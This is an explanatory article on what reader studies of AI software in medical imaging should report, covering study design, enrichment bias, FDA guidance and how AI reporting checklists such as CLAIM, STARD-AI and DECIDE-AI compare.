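# Reporting standards for reader studies of AI in medical imaging: what papers should disclose about datasets, reference standards and readers

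## What a reader study measures and why its report matters

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of medical images and investigators score their answers. In studies of artificial intelligence (AI), the clinicians, called readers, usually interpret the images twice, once alone and once with the software's output. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the software helps. Radiologists also use the method to compare one kind of scan with another.

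In the United States, makers of software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms, or nodules on chest X-rays, must show that it improves the performance of the people who read those images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, describes how to design a reader study that can show this in its guidance document *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). In Europe, makers must also supply clinical evidence to certify a product, but outsiders cannot see it. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for 173 certified products in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* and note that journal papers are often the only accessible source. A hospital deciding whether to buy a product cannot look at the study's images or question its readers, so if the paper leaves out how the investigators chose the cases, the hospital cannot tell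 whether the result would hold for its own patients.

### How a reader study runs

Suppose a company has software that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays. The investigators first choose the cases, each of which is one patient's examination as a reader sees it. They usually take cases from hospital archives under written inclusion and exclusion rules, and they must exclude any case used to develop the software.

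Next, the researchers choose the reference standard, the method that decides the correct answer for each case. It may be a biopsy, a later scan, a period of follow-up without cancer, or the judgement of experienced clinicians. The FDA advises that clinicians who help to set the reference standard should not also serve as readers, because they would be assessed against answers they helped to decide.

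Investigators recruit readers, ideally people like those who will use the software in practice, and train them on cases that do not appear in the test. Each reader interprets the test cases with and without AI. In a sequential design, the reader records an unaided answer, then immediately sees the AI's marks and may revise that answer. In a cross-over design, the two readings take place in separate sessions. Readers interpret half the cases without AI and half with it in the first session, then swap the halves in the second. A washout period between sessions, for which the FDA recommends at least four weeks, lets readers forget the images.

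The last step is scoring. A reader typically makes a decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and often rates suspicion on a scale up to 100. If readers must also locate the lesion, the investigators need a rule for what counts as finding it, such as how far the reader's mark must overlap the true location.

Most such studies use several readers and many cases, a design known as multi-reader multi-case (MRMC). A single radiologist may improve with AI because that radiologist was having trouble, and a handful of cases may happen to suit the software. With more readers and cases, investigators can estimate how much results vary across both and widen the confidence interval to match. In a fully crossed study, every reader interprets every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a 2014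 paper on CT scans of the colon, describes the main alternative, the split-plot design, in which readers do not all interpret the same cases.

### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and enrichment

Here are invented counts for one reader and 200 chest X-rays, 100 from patients with cancer and 100 from patients without.

| | Reader calls it positive | Reader calls it negative |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, 100 cases with cancer | 67 | 33 |
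| Unaided, 100 cases without cancer | 18 | 82 |
| Aided, 100 cases with cancer | 79 | 21 |
| Aided, 100 cases without cancer | 13 | 87 |

Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, is 67% without the software and 79% with it. Specificity, the share of disease-free cases that the reader calls negative, is 82% without it and 87% with it. With the software, this reader finds 12 more cancers and raises 5 fewer false alarms.

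Both figures depend on how suspicious a reader must be before acting. The same unaided reader might catch 45 cancers with 5 false alarms by calling a case positive only when almost certain, or 85 cancers with 40 false alarms by calling it positive on the slightest suspicion. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, summarises accuracy over all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joining the three points in this example with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.81. The AUC is also the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen disease-free one, with ties counting half.

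The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve for the primary analysis because the AUC allows comparison between readers who differ in how cautious they are. But the AUC can hide differences that matter in a clinic. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, point out that it averages over thresholds no screening programme would use, and that two systems with the same AUC can behave very differently at the threshold a programme does use. The FDA therefore also asks for sensitivity and specificity, calculated from the reader's actual decision rather than derived afterwards from the ratings.

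Half of the cases in the table have cancer, a much larger share than in real screening. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, studied 117,709 mammography examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. Of these, 937 (about 8 in every 1,000) had a cancer that radiologists found at screening or that came to light later. At that rate, investigators would need some 12,600 examinations to collect 100 cancers. Ten readers interpreting all of them twice would make about 250,000 readings, compared with 4,000 for the 200 cases in the table. Investigators therefore use enrichment, which means including more diseased or more difficult cases than occur in practice.

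Enrichment distorts some results simply by raising the share of cases that are cancers. In the table, 67 of the reader's 85 unaided positive calls are right. With the same sensitivity and specificity among 1,000 people of whom 8 have cancer, the reader would make about 184 positive calls, and about 5 of them would be right. Sensitivity and specificity do not change arithmetically in this way, but they can change if readers behave differently. Readers who work out that half the cases are cancers may call more cases positive than they would at work. If a study adds difficult cases and the software helps most with those, the measured benefit will exceed the benefit in ordinary practice. The FDA still encourages such "stress tests" because they show how the software performs in important subgroups and need fewer cases.

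### Between the standalone test and the trial

Antonissen and colleagues sort the evidence for AI products into levels, adapting a scheme that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. Level 2 is standalone performance, the AI's accuracy without a reader. Level 3, which includes reader studies, is the AI's added value to diagnosis. Levels 4 and 5 cover patient management and health, and level 6 covers the cost to society. Of the 421 papers they added in their 2023 update, 57% tested standalone accuracy and about 24% reached level 3 or higher.

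The Norwegian study is a standalone test, and it shows the limits of such tests. Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial program, on stored mammograms from an ordinary screening programme and obtained AUCs of 0.908 for version 1.7 and 0.928 for version 2.1. Because the software was tested without readers, nobody's memory or mood could affect the result. Version 1.7 gave its highest risk score to 90 of the 200 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after radiologists failed to detect them. The study could not determine how many of those 90 cancers would have been caught earlier if radiologists had used the software. Version 1.7 gave the same score to 11,963 examinations in all, and a radiologist looking at one of those flags might have called the woman back or dismissed it as another false alarm.

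A reader study can answer that kind of question, at least in the laboratory. Because the same people read the same cases both ways, differences in reader skill and case difficulty largely cancel out, and a few hundred images can be enough. But the setting is artificial. Readers know that no patient's care depends on their answers, and they may work more slowly or less carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic.

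A trial in patient care avoids the artificial conditions of a reader study. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The trial used the older of the two Transpara versions that Larsen and colleagues tested. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which no reader study can measure. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval was below 1.20, the limit the investigators had set for calling AI-supported screening no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

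Trials have limits too. In MASAI, the software also decided which examinations went to one radiologist and which to two, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the marks on the screen. Each woman's mammogram was read in only one arm, so the trial cannot show which radiologists the software helped and which it misled. Trials are also slow. Enrolment in MASAI took 20 months, followed by a wait for interval cancers to appear. For most products, a reader study is likely to be the strongest evidence available for some time.

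### Reporting guidelines and risk-of-bias tools

A reporting guideline lists what a paper must state, while a risk-of-bias tool is used to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its result. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of questions about methods.

A paper might report that readers saw the same images again, with AI, three hours after the first reading. That satisfies any guideline that requires papers to state the interval between readings, but the study does badly on a risk-of-bias tool because three hours is too short for readers to forget much. Another study might have a careful six-week washout that its paper doesn't mention. The design is sound, but because the report leaves out the interval, an outside assessor can only enter "unclear".

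Specialists also confuse reporting guidelines with risk-of-bias tools. Ciurescu and colleagues acknowledge that their original submission described TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction model papers, as a risk-of-bias tool. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, lists PROBAST+AI, a risk-of-bias tool, as a reporting guideline in its table. This confusion can lead people to take a high score on a reporting guideline as proof of a good study. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, a 2026 framework that separates completeness of reporting from risk of bias, identifies QUADAS-C as the relevant risk-of-bias tool for comparisons of aided and unaided reading.

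### Thirty-four reader studies of cancer

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available overview of reader studies. Its search found 34 MRMC studies, published between January 2014 and February 2024, that compared cancer diagnosis with and without AI. Sixteen concerned lung cancer, and the rest covered other sites, from the brain to the ovaries. All used X-rays, CT or MRI, and none used mammograms.

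The studies were typically small, with a median of 5.5 readers and 159.5 images. Half of them had between 4 and 10 readers, and the number of images ranged from 28 to 1,166. On average, 49% of the cases were cancerous, so the even split in the table of counts is close to the average.

Zhao and colleagues could pool 23 of the studies. Sensitivity was 0.67 for clinicians alone (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.74) and 0.79 with AI (0.71 to 0.88). Specificity was 0.82 alone (0.75 to 0.88) and 0.87 with AI (0.82 to 0.91). Taken at face value, the sensitivity figures mean that clinicians using AI found 12 more of every 100 cancers, but Zhao and colleagues report that the overall difference was not statistically significant.

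That verdict deserves less weight than it seems to carry. The two intervals for sensitivity overlap only between 0.71 and 0.74, and the reviewers had to compare them side by side because only two of the 34 studies had published a confidence interval for the difference itself. Comparing separate intervals ignores the main strength of the design, that the same readers saw the same cases, and can easily miss a real gain. The pooled gain is also uncertain because only one of the pooled studies explicitly stated the threshold at which a reading counted as positive, so the averages mix cautious and liberal readers in unknown proportions. Better reporting in the original papers would have resolved much of this uncertainty with little extra work.

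The review also contains errors. Unaided sensitivity is 0.67 in the abstract but 0.66 in the text. The text gives 18 as the largest number of readers, but the table lists a study with 25. A more serious error concerns a check in which the reviewers removed studies with no washout or no information on reading order. In the table, sensitivity rises with AI from 0.61 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.81 to 0.87. The sentence reporting this check has the labels swapped, so anyone who copied it would conclude that AI made clinicians much worse.

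The three most important disclosures for interpreting figures like these are where the cases came from, how the investigators decided the correct answers, and who the readers were. In two of the studies, unaided readers did so poorly that their results fell outside the range the reviewers' model predicted, and in each study one of these details explained why. Sui and colleagues tested three radiologists on 100 chest CT scans, 52 of which showed oesophageal cancers that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed, so clinicians working without AI were bound to do poorly.

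A flawed reference standard can distort a study's results in ways that are harder to notice. Twelve of the 34 studies used a group's consensus as the reference standard, and the reviewers' table lists the standard only as "unclear" for three others. When a panel of radiologists sets the standard from the images, the study measures agreement with that panel. Suppose the panel in the worked example had missed 10 cancers that the unaided reader correctly flagged. Those 10 would be counted among the reader's 18 false alarms, and the reader's true specificity would be 82 out of 90, or 91%, instead of 82%.

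The other outlier depended on the choice of readers. Nakagawa and colleagues had readers judge whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had invaded the eye socket, which experienced head and neck radiologists normally do. The two readers were general radiologists with six and three years of experience. Their specificity rose from 0.48 to 0.96 with AI, one of the most striking gains in the review, but those figures don't show how much a specialist would have gained.

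## Which reporting checklist applies and what each one asks

We can interpret Nakagawa and colleagues' result only because they reported their readers' experience. A good checklist prompts authors to include such details. But none of the main checklists for medical AI is specific to reader studies, so researchers have to combine several, and anyone relying on their paper needs to know what each checklist leaves out.

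### Choosing by type of study

Six questions lead to the right checklist. A study can need more than one, so it is worth going through them all.

1. Did the investigators assign patients at random to care with or without AI? The paper should follow CONSORT-AI. The protocol, which is the plan that investigators write before a trial starts, should follow SPIRIT-AI.
2. Did clinicians use the AI on current patients, in a small early study where its output could affect their care? Use DECIDE-AI, whatever the study's design.
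3. Did the study measure how accurately a test identifies a condition, compared with a reference standard? Use STARD-AI.
4. Did the study develop or test an AI model on medical images? Use CLAIM 2024.
5. Did it develop or test a model that estimates a patient's probability of having a disease, or of developing one later? Use TRIPOD+AI.
6. Is the AI a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data that people then adapt to many tasks? Language models such as those behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Add REFINE, FLAIR or MI-CLEAR-LLM to whatever the earlier questions produced.

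The answer to the first question is yes for MASAI, the Swedish screening trial. The answers to the third and fourth are yes for Larsen and colleagues' test of Transpara on stored mammograms. For a reader study on archived images, the answer to the third is yes, and the answer to the fourth is also yes if the paper reports how developers built the model or how well it performs alone.

STARD-AI and CLAIM overlap a good deal. CLAIM has six items on the model's architecture and training, including the initial values of its parameters, which suits a paper introducing a new model. STARD-AI has only two items on the model but covers the test itself in more detail than CLAIM does, including what the people interpreting it knew about each patient.

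### Where the checklists come from

Most of these checklists come from Delphi surveys. The organisers draft a list of items and send it to a panel of experts, who rate each item and suggest changes without seeing who said what. The organisers then revise the list and ask the panel again. An item stays if enough of the panel supports it.

CLAIM first appeared in 2020. Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024) present the current version in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They recruited 73 volunteers for a two-round survey, including imaging physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians, and 72 completed both rounds. The current checklist has 44 items, and authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each.

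The update also recommends "reference standard" in place of "ground truth", because the label on a medical image may itself be uncertain. It recommends "internal testing" or "external testing" in place of "validation", because machine learning researchers use "validation" for tuning a model, while clinicians may take it to mean testing whether the model is right. Tejani and colleagues did not design CLAIM as a scoring system, although some researchers have used it as one.

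STARD is older and broader, covering studies of any diagnostic test, from a blood test to a scan. The first version appeared in 2003, and the 2015 version has 30 items. The EQUATOR Network, an organisation that promotes reporting guidelines, publishes these items as a form for authors to fill in, called *The STARD reporting checklist*.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the AI version, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in September 2025. To develop it, they first reviewed the literature, surveyed experts and consulted patients. They then ran a Delphi survey with more than 240 people and held a meeting to settle the list. They count 18 items as new or modified compared with STARD 2015.

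*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. Several of its additions to STARD matter for reader studies. Item 11 covers the source of the data, and item 12 covers who annotated it. Under item 28, authors state whether the dataset has the mix of disease they would expect among the intended patients, so a paper on an enriched reader study should disclose the enrichment there.

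The numbering also changed. Item 12 covers cut-offs in STARD 2015 and annotators in STARD-AI, so a citation of a STARD item should include the version.

CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI came from the same survey. CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*) adds 14 items to CONSORT 2010, the general checklist for randomised trials. SPIRIT-AI (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*) adds 15 items to SPIRIT 2013, the equivalent checklist for trial protocols. The first survey round drew 103 responses and the second 91. In January 2020, 31 people met for two days to vote on the items, each of which needed 80% of the votes. An item on how investigators handled poor-quality or missing data got 77% at first,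 then 97% after the group reworded it.

CONSORT and SPIRIT, the parent checklists, both had new editions in 2025. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI still use the older editions' item numbers, so authors who use a current parent checklist will need to match the items by subject.

DECIDE-AI (2022) covers studies that fall between laboratory tests and large trials. It has 17 items specific to AI, some in several parts, and 10 general ones. Its survey had 123 respondents in the first round and 138 in the second, and 16 people took part in the final meeting. They discussed adding items on whether clinicians trust the software and whether they can interpret its output, but neither was included because there is no accepted way to measure either. An item's absence from a consensus checklist is therefore weak evidence that experts thought the subject unimportant.

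TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop, test or update prediction models. It focuses on the model's performance, so a reader study needs it only if the same paper also develops or tests such a model.

The newest checklists cover language and foundation models, whose output can change when the prompt is reworded or when the same prompt is run again. Older checklists contain little about either problem.

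Three of the new checklists are relevant to imaging. MI-CLEAR-LLM is a minimum list for studies of accuracy, focused on prompts, randomness and how researchers gained access to the model, according to Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*. For *Guidelines for Reporting Studies on Large Language Models in Radiology*, Kottlors, Iuga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 radiology studies and then had 20 experts agree on the 32 items of FLAIR. REFINE covers foundation models in all of medicine, including those that interpret images. Like CLAIM, it has 44 items, so a paper that mentions only "the 44-item checklist" is ambiguous.

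For a reader study of a model that interprets images, REFINE is probably the best of the three because it covers images explicitly and has items on where the AI enters the clinical workflow and on any measured benefit to clinicians. Mese and colleagues intend it as a supplement, and advise using CONSORT-AI for the trial and REFINE for the model in a randomised trial of a language model. However, nobody outside the project piloted the list before its release, and the 54 panellists accepted all 39 items in the first draft, some with changes.

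### What the checklists cover, item by item

The table gives the item numbers for seven things a person judging a reader study needs to know. The CONSORT-AI column includes items from its parent, CONSORT 2010. The last column refers to sections of the FDA's 2022 guidance.

| | CLAIM 2024 | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI | DECIDE-AI | CONSORT-AI | FDA 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case source | 7 | 8 | 9, 11 | 5a | 4b, 5(ii) | V |
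| Case selection | 8, 35 | 6, 7, 9 | 7, 8, 10 | 3a | 4a(i), 4a(ii) | V |
| Reference standard | 14, 15 | 10b, 11, 12b | 16a, 16b, 16c | None | None | VI |
| Annotators' expertise | 16 | None | 12 | None | None | VI |
| Readers' expertise | None | None | 15d (level required) | 3b, 9b | 5(iv) (level required) | IV |
| Reader training | None | None | None | 3c | 5(iv), 5(vi) (explanatory notes) | IV.F |
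| Reading order | None | None | None | None | None | IV.C |

The checklists cover cases well. CLAIM and STARD-AI, the two a reader study is most likely to use, also cover the reference standard and the people who set it. Coverage is less thorough in the last three rows, on the readers and what they did.

CLAIM covers the annotators who set the reference standard but has no item on the readers being tested. Item 16 covers the number of annotators, their qualifications, and the instructions and training they received. Item 17 covers how they labelled the test images, and item 18 how much they disagreed and how the investigators resolved it. If three radiologists set the reference standard and ten others read the cases, a paper can satisfy all 44 items without reporting the ten readers' experience. Someone skimming the methods may well mistake "three radiologists with 15 years' experience" for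 the readers.

The gap exists because CLAIM is meant for evaluating AI models. Tejani and colleagues define the reference standard as the benchmark for measuring the performance of an AI model, not of clinicians.

The 2003 version of STARD included an item on the number, training and expertise of the people who carried out and interpreted the tests. The EQUATOR Network's list for the 2015 version has no such item, so a paper can follow STARD 2015 without reporting who the readers were. Item 13a does require it to report whether the readers had access to clinical information and to the reference standard results.

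I would not rely on item 10a to fill the gap. It requires a description of the test detailed enough for others to replicate it, which arguably includes what kind of person did the reading. But someone who has described the scanner, the software and the display could reasonably think they had completed the item.

 

Under item 15d of STARD-AI, authors specify the software's intended user and the level of expertise that user needs. The readers in the study may be different from the intended users. For example, if a company designed its software for radiologists but tested it with first-year trainees, a paper could truthfully answer item 15d with "radiologists" and not mention the trainees there.

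CONSORT-AI has a similar weakness. Item 5(iv) covers the expertise required of people who handle the data going into the AI, such as a clinician who selects the part of an image for it to analyse. The notes on items 5(iv) and 5(vi) add that authors should describe any training. Liu and colleagues mention that journal editors often found such details missing from the trial reports they received.

DECIDE-AI is the only one of the five with items on the clinicians who actually took part. Authors state how they recruited these users, by what criteria, and how they decided on the number (3b). They also describe any training before the study (3c) and report the users' characteristics alongside those of the patients (9b). After long debate, the experts who wrote DECIDE-AI concluded that clinicians using the software count as study participants, partly because a user's experience can change how well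 the software works. The same argument applies to reader studies, but DECIDE-AI covers only studies in which the AI can affect the care of real patients.

None of the five checklists has an item on reading order, probably because most trials and accuracy studies don't have anyone interpret the same case twice. Without a repeat reading, memory of the first can't influence the second.

Item 5.2 of REFINE covers the number, specialty, experience and training of "human evaluators", meaning people who grade the model's output. It does not cover radiologists who read scans with the model's help, although authors could sensibly report the same details about them.

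### The FDA guidance on reader studies

The last column of the table is full because the FDA wrote its guidance for reader studies. The FDA recommends that companies report the readers' qualifications, experience and training, and justify the numbers of readers and cases on statistical and clinical grounds. Companies should also explain how they randomised readers, cases and reading conditions, and include a flowchart. A company that departs from the recommended washout period should supply data to support its choice.

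The FDA's guidance calls for details about readers because a few readers with similar training, for example all from one clinic, may not represent the wider group who will use the software. The FDA treats this as a form of selection bias, comparable to choosing unrepresentative patients.

The guidance is non-binding, so a company may take a different approach if it meets the law. A separate regulation creates the legal duty to show that readers improve.

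It also covers only detection software, which directs attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. The FDA excludes software that it classes as a diagnostic aid, such as software that helps judge whether a known lesion is malignant. It also excludes triage software, which alerts clinicians to urgent scans, and software for use during operations. It advises makers of excluded products to contact the agency.

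The guidance covers what companies send to the FDA, so a company can give the agency a full account of its readers and then publish a journal paper that leaves most of it out. The guidance is also fairly old, since the FDA first issued it in 2012 and described the 2022 changes as minor.

### The 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices

FDA's newer *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, has a much wider scope, covering every kind of medical device that includes AI. It sets out what companies should include in an application to market such a device and how they should manage the device afterwards, with appendices on testing performance and usability. Each page is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation".

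The FDA has slowly moved the draft up its list of priorities. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency intends to publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October 2026 that finalising the guidance, then still a draft, had become a top priority for fiscal year 2027. That does not guarantee publication within the year, since the 2027 lists include a final document held over from the year before.

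Authors planning a reader study do not need to wait for the final version of the FDA's draft guidance. The FDA states in the draft that applicable recommendations in its other guidance documents continue to apply, so the 2022 guidance should remain in force. The final version would also be non-binding.

There is even less for generative AI, which produces new text or images. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and invited comments. The law firm Katten notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect.

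### Ten radiologists and 200 CT scans

Suppose ten radiologists each read 200 archived chest CT scans from two hospitals, once with software that marks possible nodules and once without. Three other radiologists set the reference standard.

The answer to the first two questions in the procedure is no. The investigators may randomise the order in which each radiologist reads the scans, but they do not assign patients to different care, so CONSORT-AI does not apply. DECIDE-AI is not the main checklist because the scans are old and nobody's treatment depends on the readings.

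The answer to the third question is yes, so STARD-AI is the main checklist for the report. It covers how the 200 scans were selected, how the three radiologists decided the correct answers, what clinical information the ten readers had, and the threshold at which a reading counts as positive.

CLAIM comes next, and how much of it applies depends on the software. Authors who built the software themselves should complete the whole list, including the items on how they kept any patient's images from appearing in both the training and test data. If the software is a commercial product that its makers have already described in print, the authors can cite that description, as CLAIM allows, and mark some of the training items as not applicable. They should still complete the items on image acquisition, external testing and disagreement between annotators.

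The paper could cover every item on both checklists and still omit whether the ten radiologists were chest specialists or trainees, and whether any of them had used the software before. It could also omit that all ten read the scans without AI first and then with AI the next morning. Without these details, a hospital could not tell whether the gain came from the software, the readers' inexperience or a second look at the same scans.

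Two other documents supply most of what is missing. The authors can borrow DECIDE-AI items 3b, 3c and 9b, which cover the recruitment, training and characteristics of the ten readers. They should say that they borrowed them, because claiming to have followed DECIDE-AI would lead people to think the software was in use on real patients.

Authors can use the FDA guidance's recommendations on reading sessions, which cover the order of reading, the method of randomisation, the gap between sessions and the rule for deciding whether a reader's mark has found the nodule. They should also justify the number of readers, as the guidance requests. STARD-AI and CLAIM each have an item on sample size, but authors can satisfy it by explaining why they chose 200 scans without explaining why they chose ten radiologists.

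The FDA guidance would not formally apply if the software sorted scans by urgency instead of marking nodules. Its advice on reading order would still be worth following, because radiologists may remember a scan they have already read, whatever the software does.

Other changes to the study would alter the combination of checklists more. If the software were a foundation model that drafted a report on each scan, the paper should also follow REFINE, which covers the prompts, the model version and the variation between runs. If the study developed a model to estimate the probability that a nodule is malignant, it would need TRIPOD+AI. If the ten radiologists used the software on their own patients in a small pilot, DECIDE-AI would become the main checklist. A later trial that randomized patients would need SPIRIT-AI for its protocol and CONSORT-AI for its results.

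It is best to choose the combination of checklists before the first reading session, because authors cannot add a washout period afterwards and may struggle to reconstruct how much training each reader had. The EQUATOR Network advises authors to use a guideline early, cite it at the end of the methods section, and attach the completed checklist with a reason for anything they left out. For this study, the authors would attach the STARD-AI and CLAIM forms and add their own short table on the readers and reading sessions, because neither form has a place for these details.

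## Reporting where the cases came from and how they were chosen

The forms have places to describe the cases, and the FDA recommends reporting a longer list of details. Papers still omit some of this information. An omission does not prove that the investigators did anything wrong, but a reviewer should assume one of the less favorable explanations until the authors supply what is missing.

### Sites, dates and scanners

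Authors should name the hospitals that supplied the images, give the first and last dates of the scans, and describe the scanners and their settings. CLAIM's item 13, new in 2024, covers the manufacturer, the slice thickness of a CT scan, the type of MRI sequence and similar settings. The FDA also recommends stating whether patients received contrast dye and breaking down the cases by site and scanner make.

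If a paper doesn't name its sites, it is safest to assume that there was only one and that the result may not hold elsewhere. The number of diseased and normal cases from each site matters too. If the cancers came from a specialist centre and the normal scans from a screening clinic with a different scanner, the software could score well by responding to the scanner instead of the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning. In a chest X-ray study included in Zhao and colleagues' review, Sim and colleagues took 150 images with lung cancer and 50 normal ones from each of four centres, so recognising the centre would not have helped the software.

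Without dates, a reviewer cannot tell whether the images come from equipment still in use or whether they could overlap with the images that developers used to train the software.

### Selection and exclusions

Investigators can take consecutive cases (every eligible patient from a period), a random sample of those patients, or a convenience series (whatever cases are easy to get). CLAIM's item 8 covers which method they used. The FDA accepts consecutive cases and notes that random or consecutive sampling can reduce selection bias. If a paper doesn't state the method, the series was probably one of convenience, and cases that someone remembered or had already labelled may be clearer than typical cases.

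A study may use different methods to choose the two halves of its test set. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a reader study, included all 129 eligible malignant lesions from 2015 to 2020 and 129 benign lesions drawn at random from the same period. One sentence is enough to report both methods.

A flow chart shows how many examinations the investigators started with, how many they removed at each step, and why. STARD 2015 calls for such a diagram, and CLAIM's item 35 covers the numbers. Removing 10 of 210 scans to reach a test set of 200 is very different from removing 1,800 of 2,000. If a paper omits these numbers, any scans removed were most likely blurred or incomplete ones, which both human readers and software find hard, so the results are probably better than a hospital would see.

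Exclusions can also make a test harder. The ultrasound study accepted only lesions with a definitive reference standard. This rule can remove lumps that looked too harmless to follow up, leaving a more difficult set of benign cases. The FDA uses the term verification bias for the distortion that arises when investigators analyse only patients with a confirmed disease status.

CLAIM's item 10 covers whether investigators used whole scans or only parts of them. If someone who knew where the tumour was picked the slices, the readers had less searching to do.

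### Numbers with and without disease

Papers should give the number of cases with and without disease, and the FDA recommends breaking these down by lesion type, size, location and stage. Zhao and colleagues could not always find these two counts. Their table has no breakdown for a study of 1,166 brain MRI images, and in a study of lung and colon cancer the status of 60 of the 188 images was unclear. Without the counts, readers cannot tell whether a sensitivity of 90% means 9 cancers out of 10 or 90 out of 100, and they cannot adjust the predictive values to a hospital's own rate of disease.

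Enrichment can also change how readers behave, as *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* showed with 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer. The investigators slipped these cases into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of women had cancer. Nine months after this phase, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The six also knew they were in a study, so the frequency of disease was not the only difference. Still, the result suggests that unaided readers may do better in an enriched study than at work, which would leave less room for the software to help.

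The investigators in the ultrasound study told their readers that about half the cases were malignant, to avoid the distortion caused by undisclosed enrichment. This gives every reader the same expectation, though not the one they would have in a clinic. If a paper doesn't report what the readers knew about the mix, a reviewer has to allow for the possibility that some of them guessed it.

### Easy and hard cancers

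The difficulty of the cases can matter even more than their number. Suppose readers find 95% of easy cancers without AI and 96% with it, but 30% of hard cancers without AI and 60% with it. The overall improvement then depends on the share of hard cancers in the test set.

| Share of cancers that are hard | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity aided | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 3.9 |
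| 20% | 82.0% | 88.8% | 6.8 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 15.5 |
| 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |

The AI and the readers are the same in every row. A company that tests its software on a set with 50% hard cancers will report a gain of 15.5 points. A hospital where 20% of cancers are hard should expect a gain of 6.8 points, less than half as much.

A test set can reasonably include extra hard cancers, because software that helps mainly with hard cancers needs testing on them and a consecutive series might contain only a handful. The FDA gives the example of a study enriched with small colon polyps to test software that detects polyps of all sizes. A hospital can work out the gain for its own mix of cancers if a paper reports the sensitivities for easy and hard cancers separately, but not if it reports only the overall gain and leaves out the mix.

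It also helps to define "hard" by something other hospitals can measure, such as polyp size, because a hospital can't tell how many of its own cases would count as "challenging cases selected by an expert".

### Why not choose cases by the AI's own performance

The FDA recommends against enriching a study with cases based on how the software performed on them. The hard cancers in the example show why. Suppose the software marks 60 of every 100 hard cancers. Readers find 80% of the marked cancers and 30% of the unmarked ones, the same 30% they would find without AI. They therefore find 48 marked and 12 unmarked cancers, which gives the 60% in the example.

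If the investigators instead run the software first and keep only the hard cancers that it marks, aided sensitivity for hard cancers rises from 60% to 80%. In a test set where half the cancers are hard, the overall gain in sensitivity rises from 15.5 to 25.5 percentage points. No hospital could get this result, because its patients will include some whose cancers the software misses. Disclosing the selection would not help much, because a hospital cannot know in advance which patients those are.

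The same thing can happen by accident, for example if investigators drop scans on which the software gave an odd result. Authors can rule this out by stating that they fixed the list of cases before running the software, and a reviewer should ask if the paper doesn't say so.

### Fifty-two cancers that radiologists had missed

Choosing cases because radiologists failed on them also biases the comparison, by lowering the unaided score. *Detection of Incidental Esophageal Cancers on Chest CT by Deep Learning* (Sui, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested software that looks for thickening in the oesophageal wall on routine chest scans. The hospital's radiologists had missed all 52 cancers in its test set, mentioned earlier, and pathology later confirmed them. The other 48 patients had no oesophageal cancer.

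The three radiologists who read the scans had five to seven years' experience. To imitate daily work, the investigators did not tell them to look for oesophageal cancer. After 30 days, the radiologists read the scans again, with green boxes around the areas the software had flagged as suspicious.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists unaided | 27.5% | 76.2% |
| Radiologists aided | 77.5% | 74.3% |
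| Software alone | 69% | 61% |

All three radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 50 points, from 25% to 77%, 31% to 81% and 27% to 75%. But this gain applies only to cancers that radiologists had already missed once. If a hospital's radiologists miss one oesophageal cancer in ten on chest CT, catching half of those would raise overall sensitivity by about 5 points. Sui and colleagues don't report how many cancers radiologists at the study hospital found in the same period, so nobody can do this calculation for that hospital.

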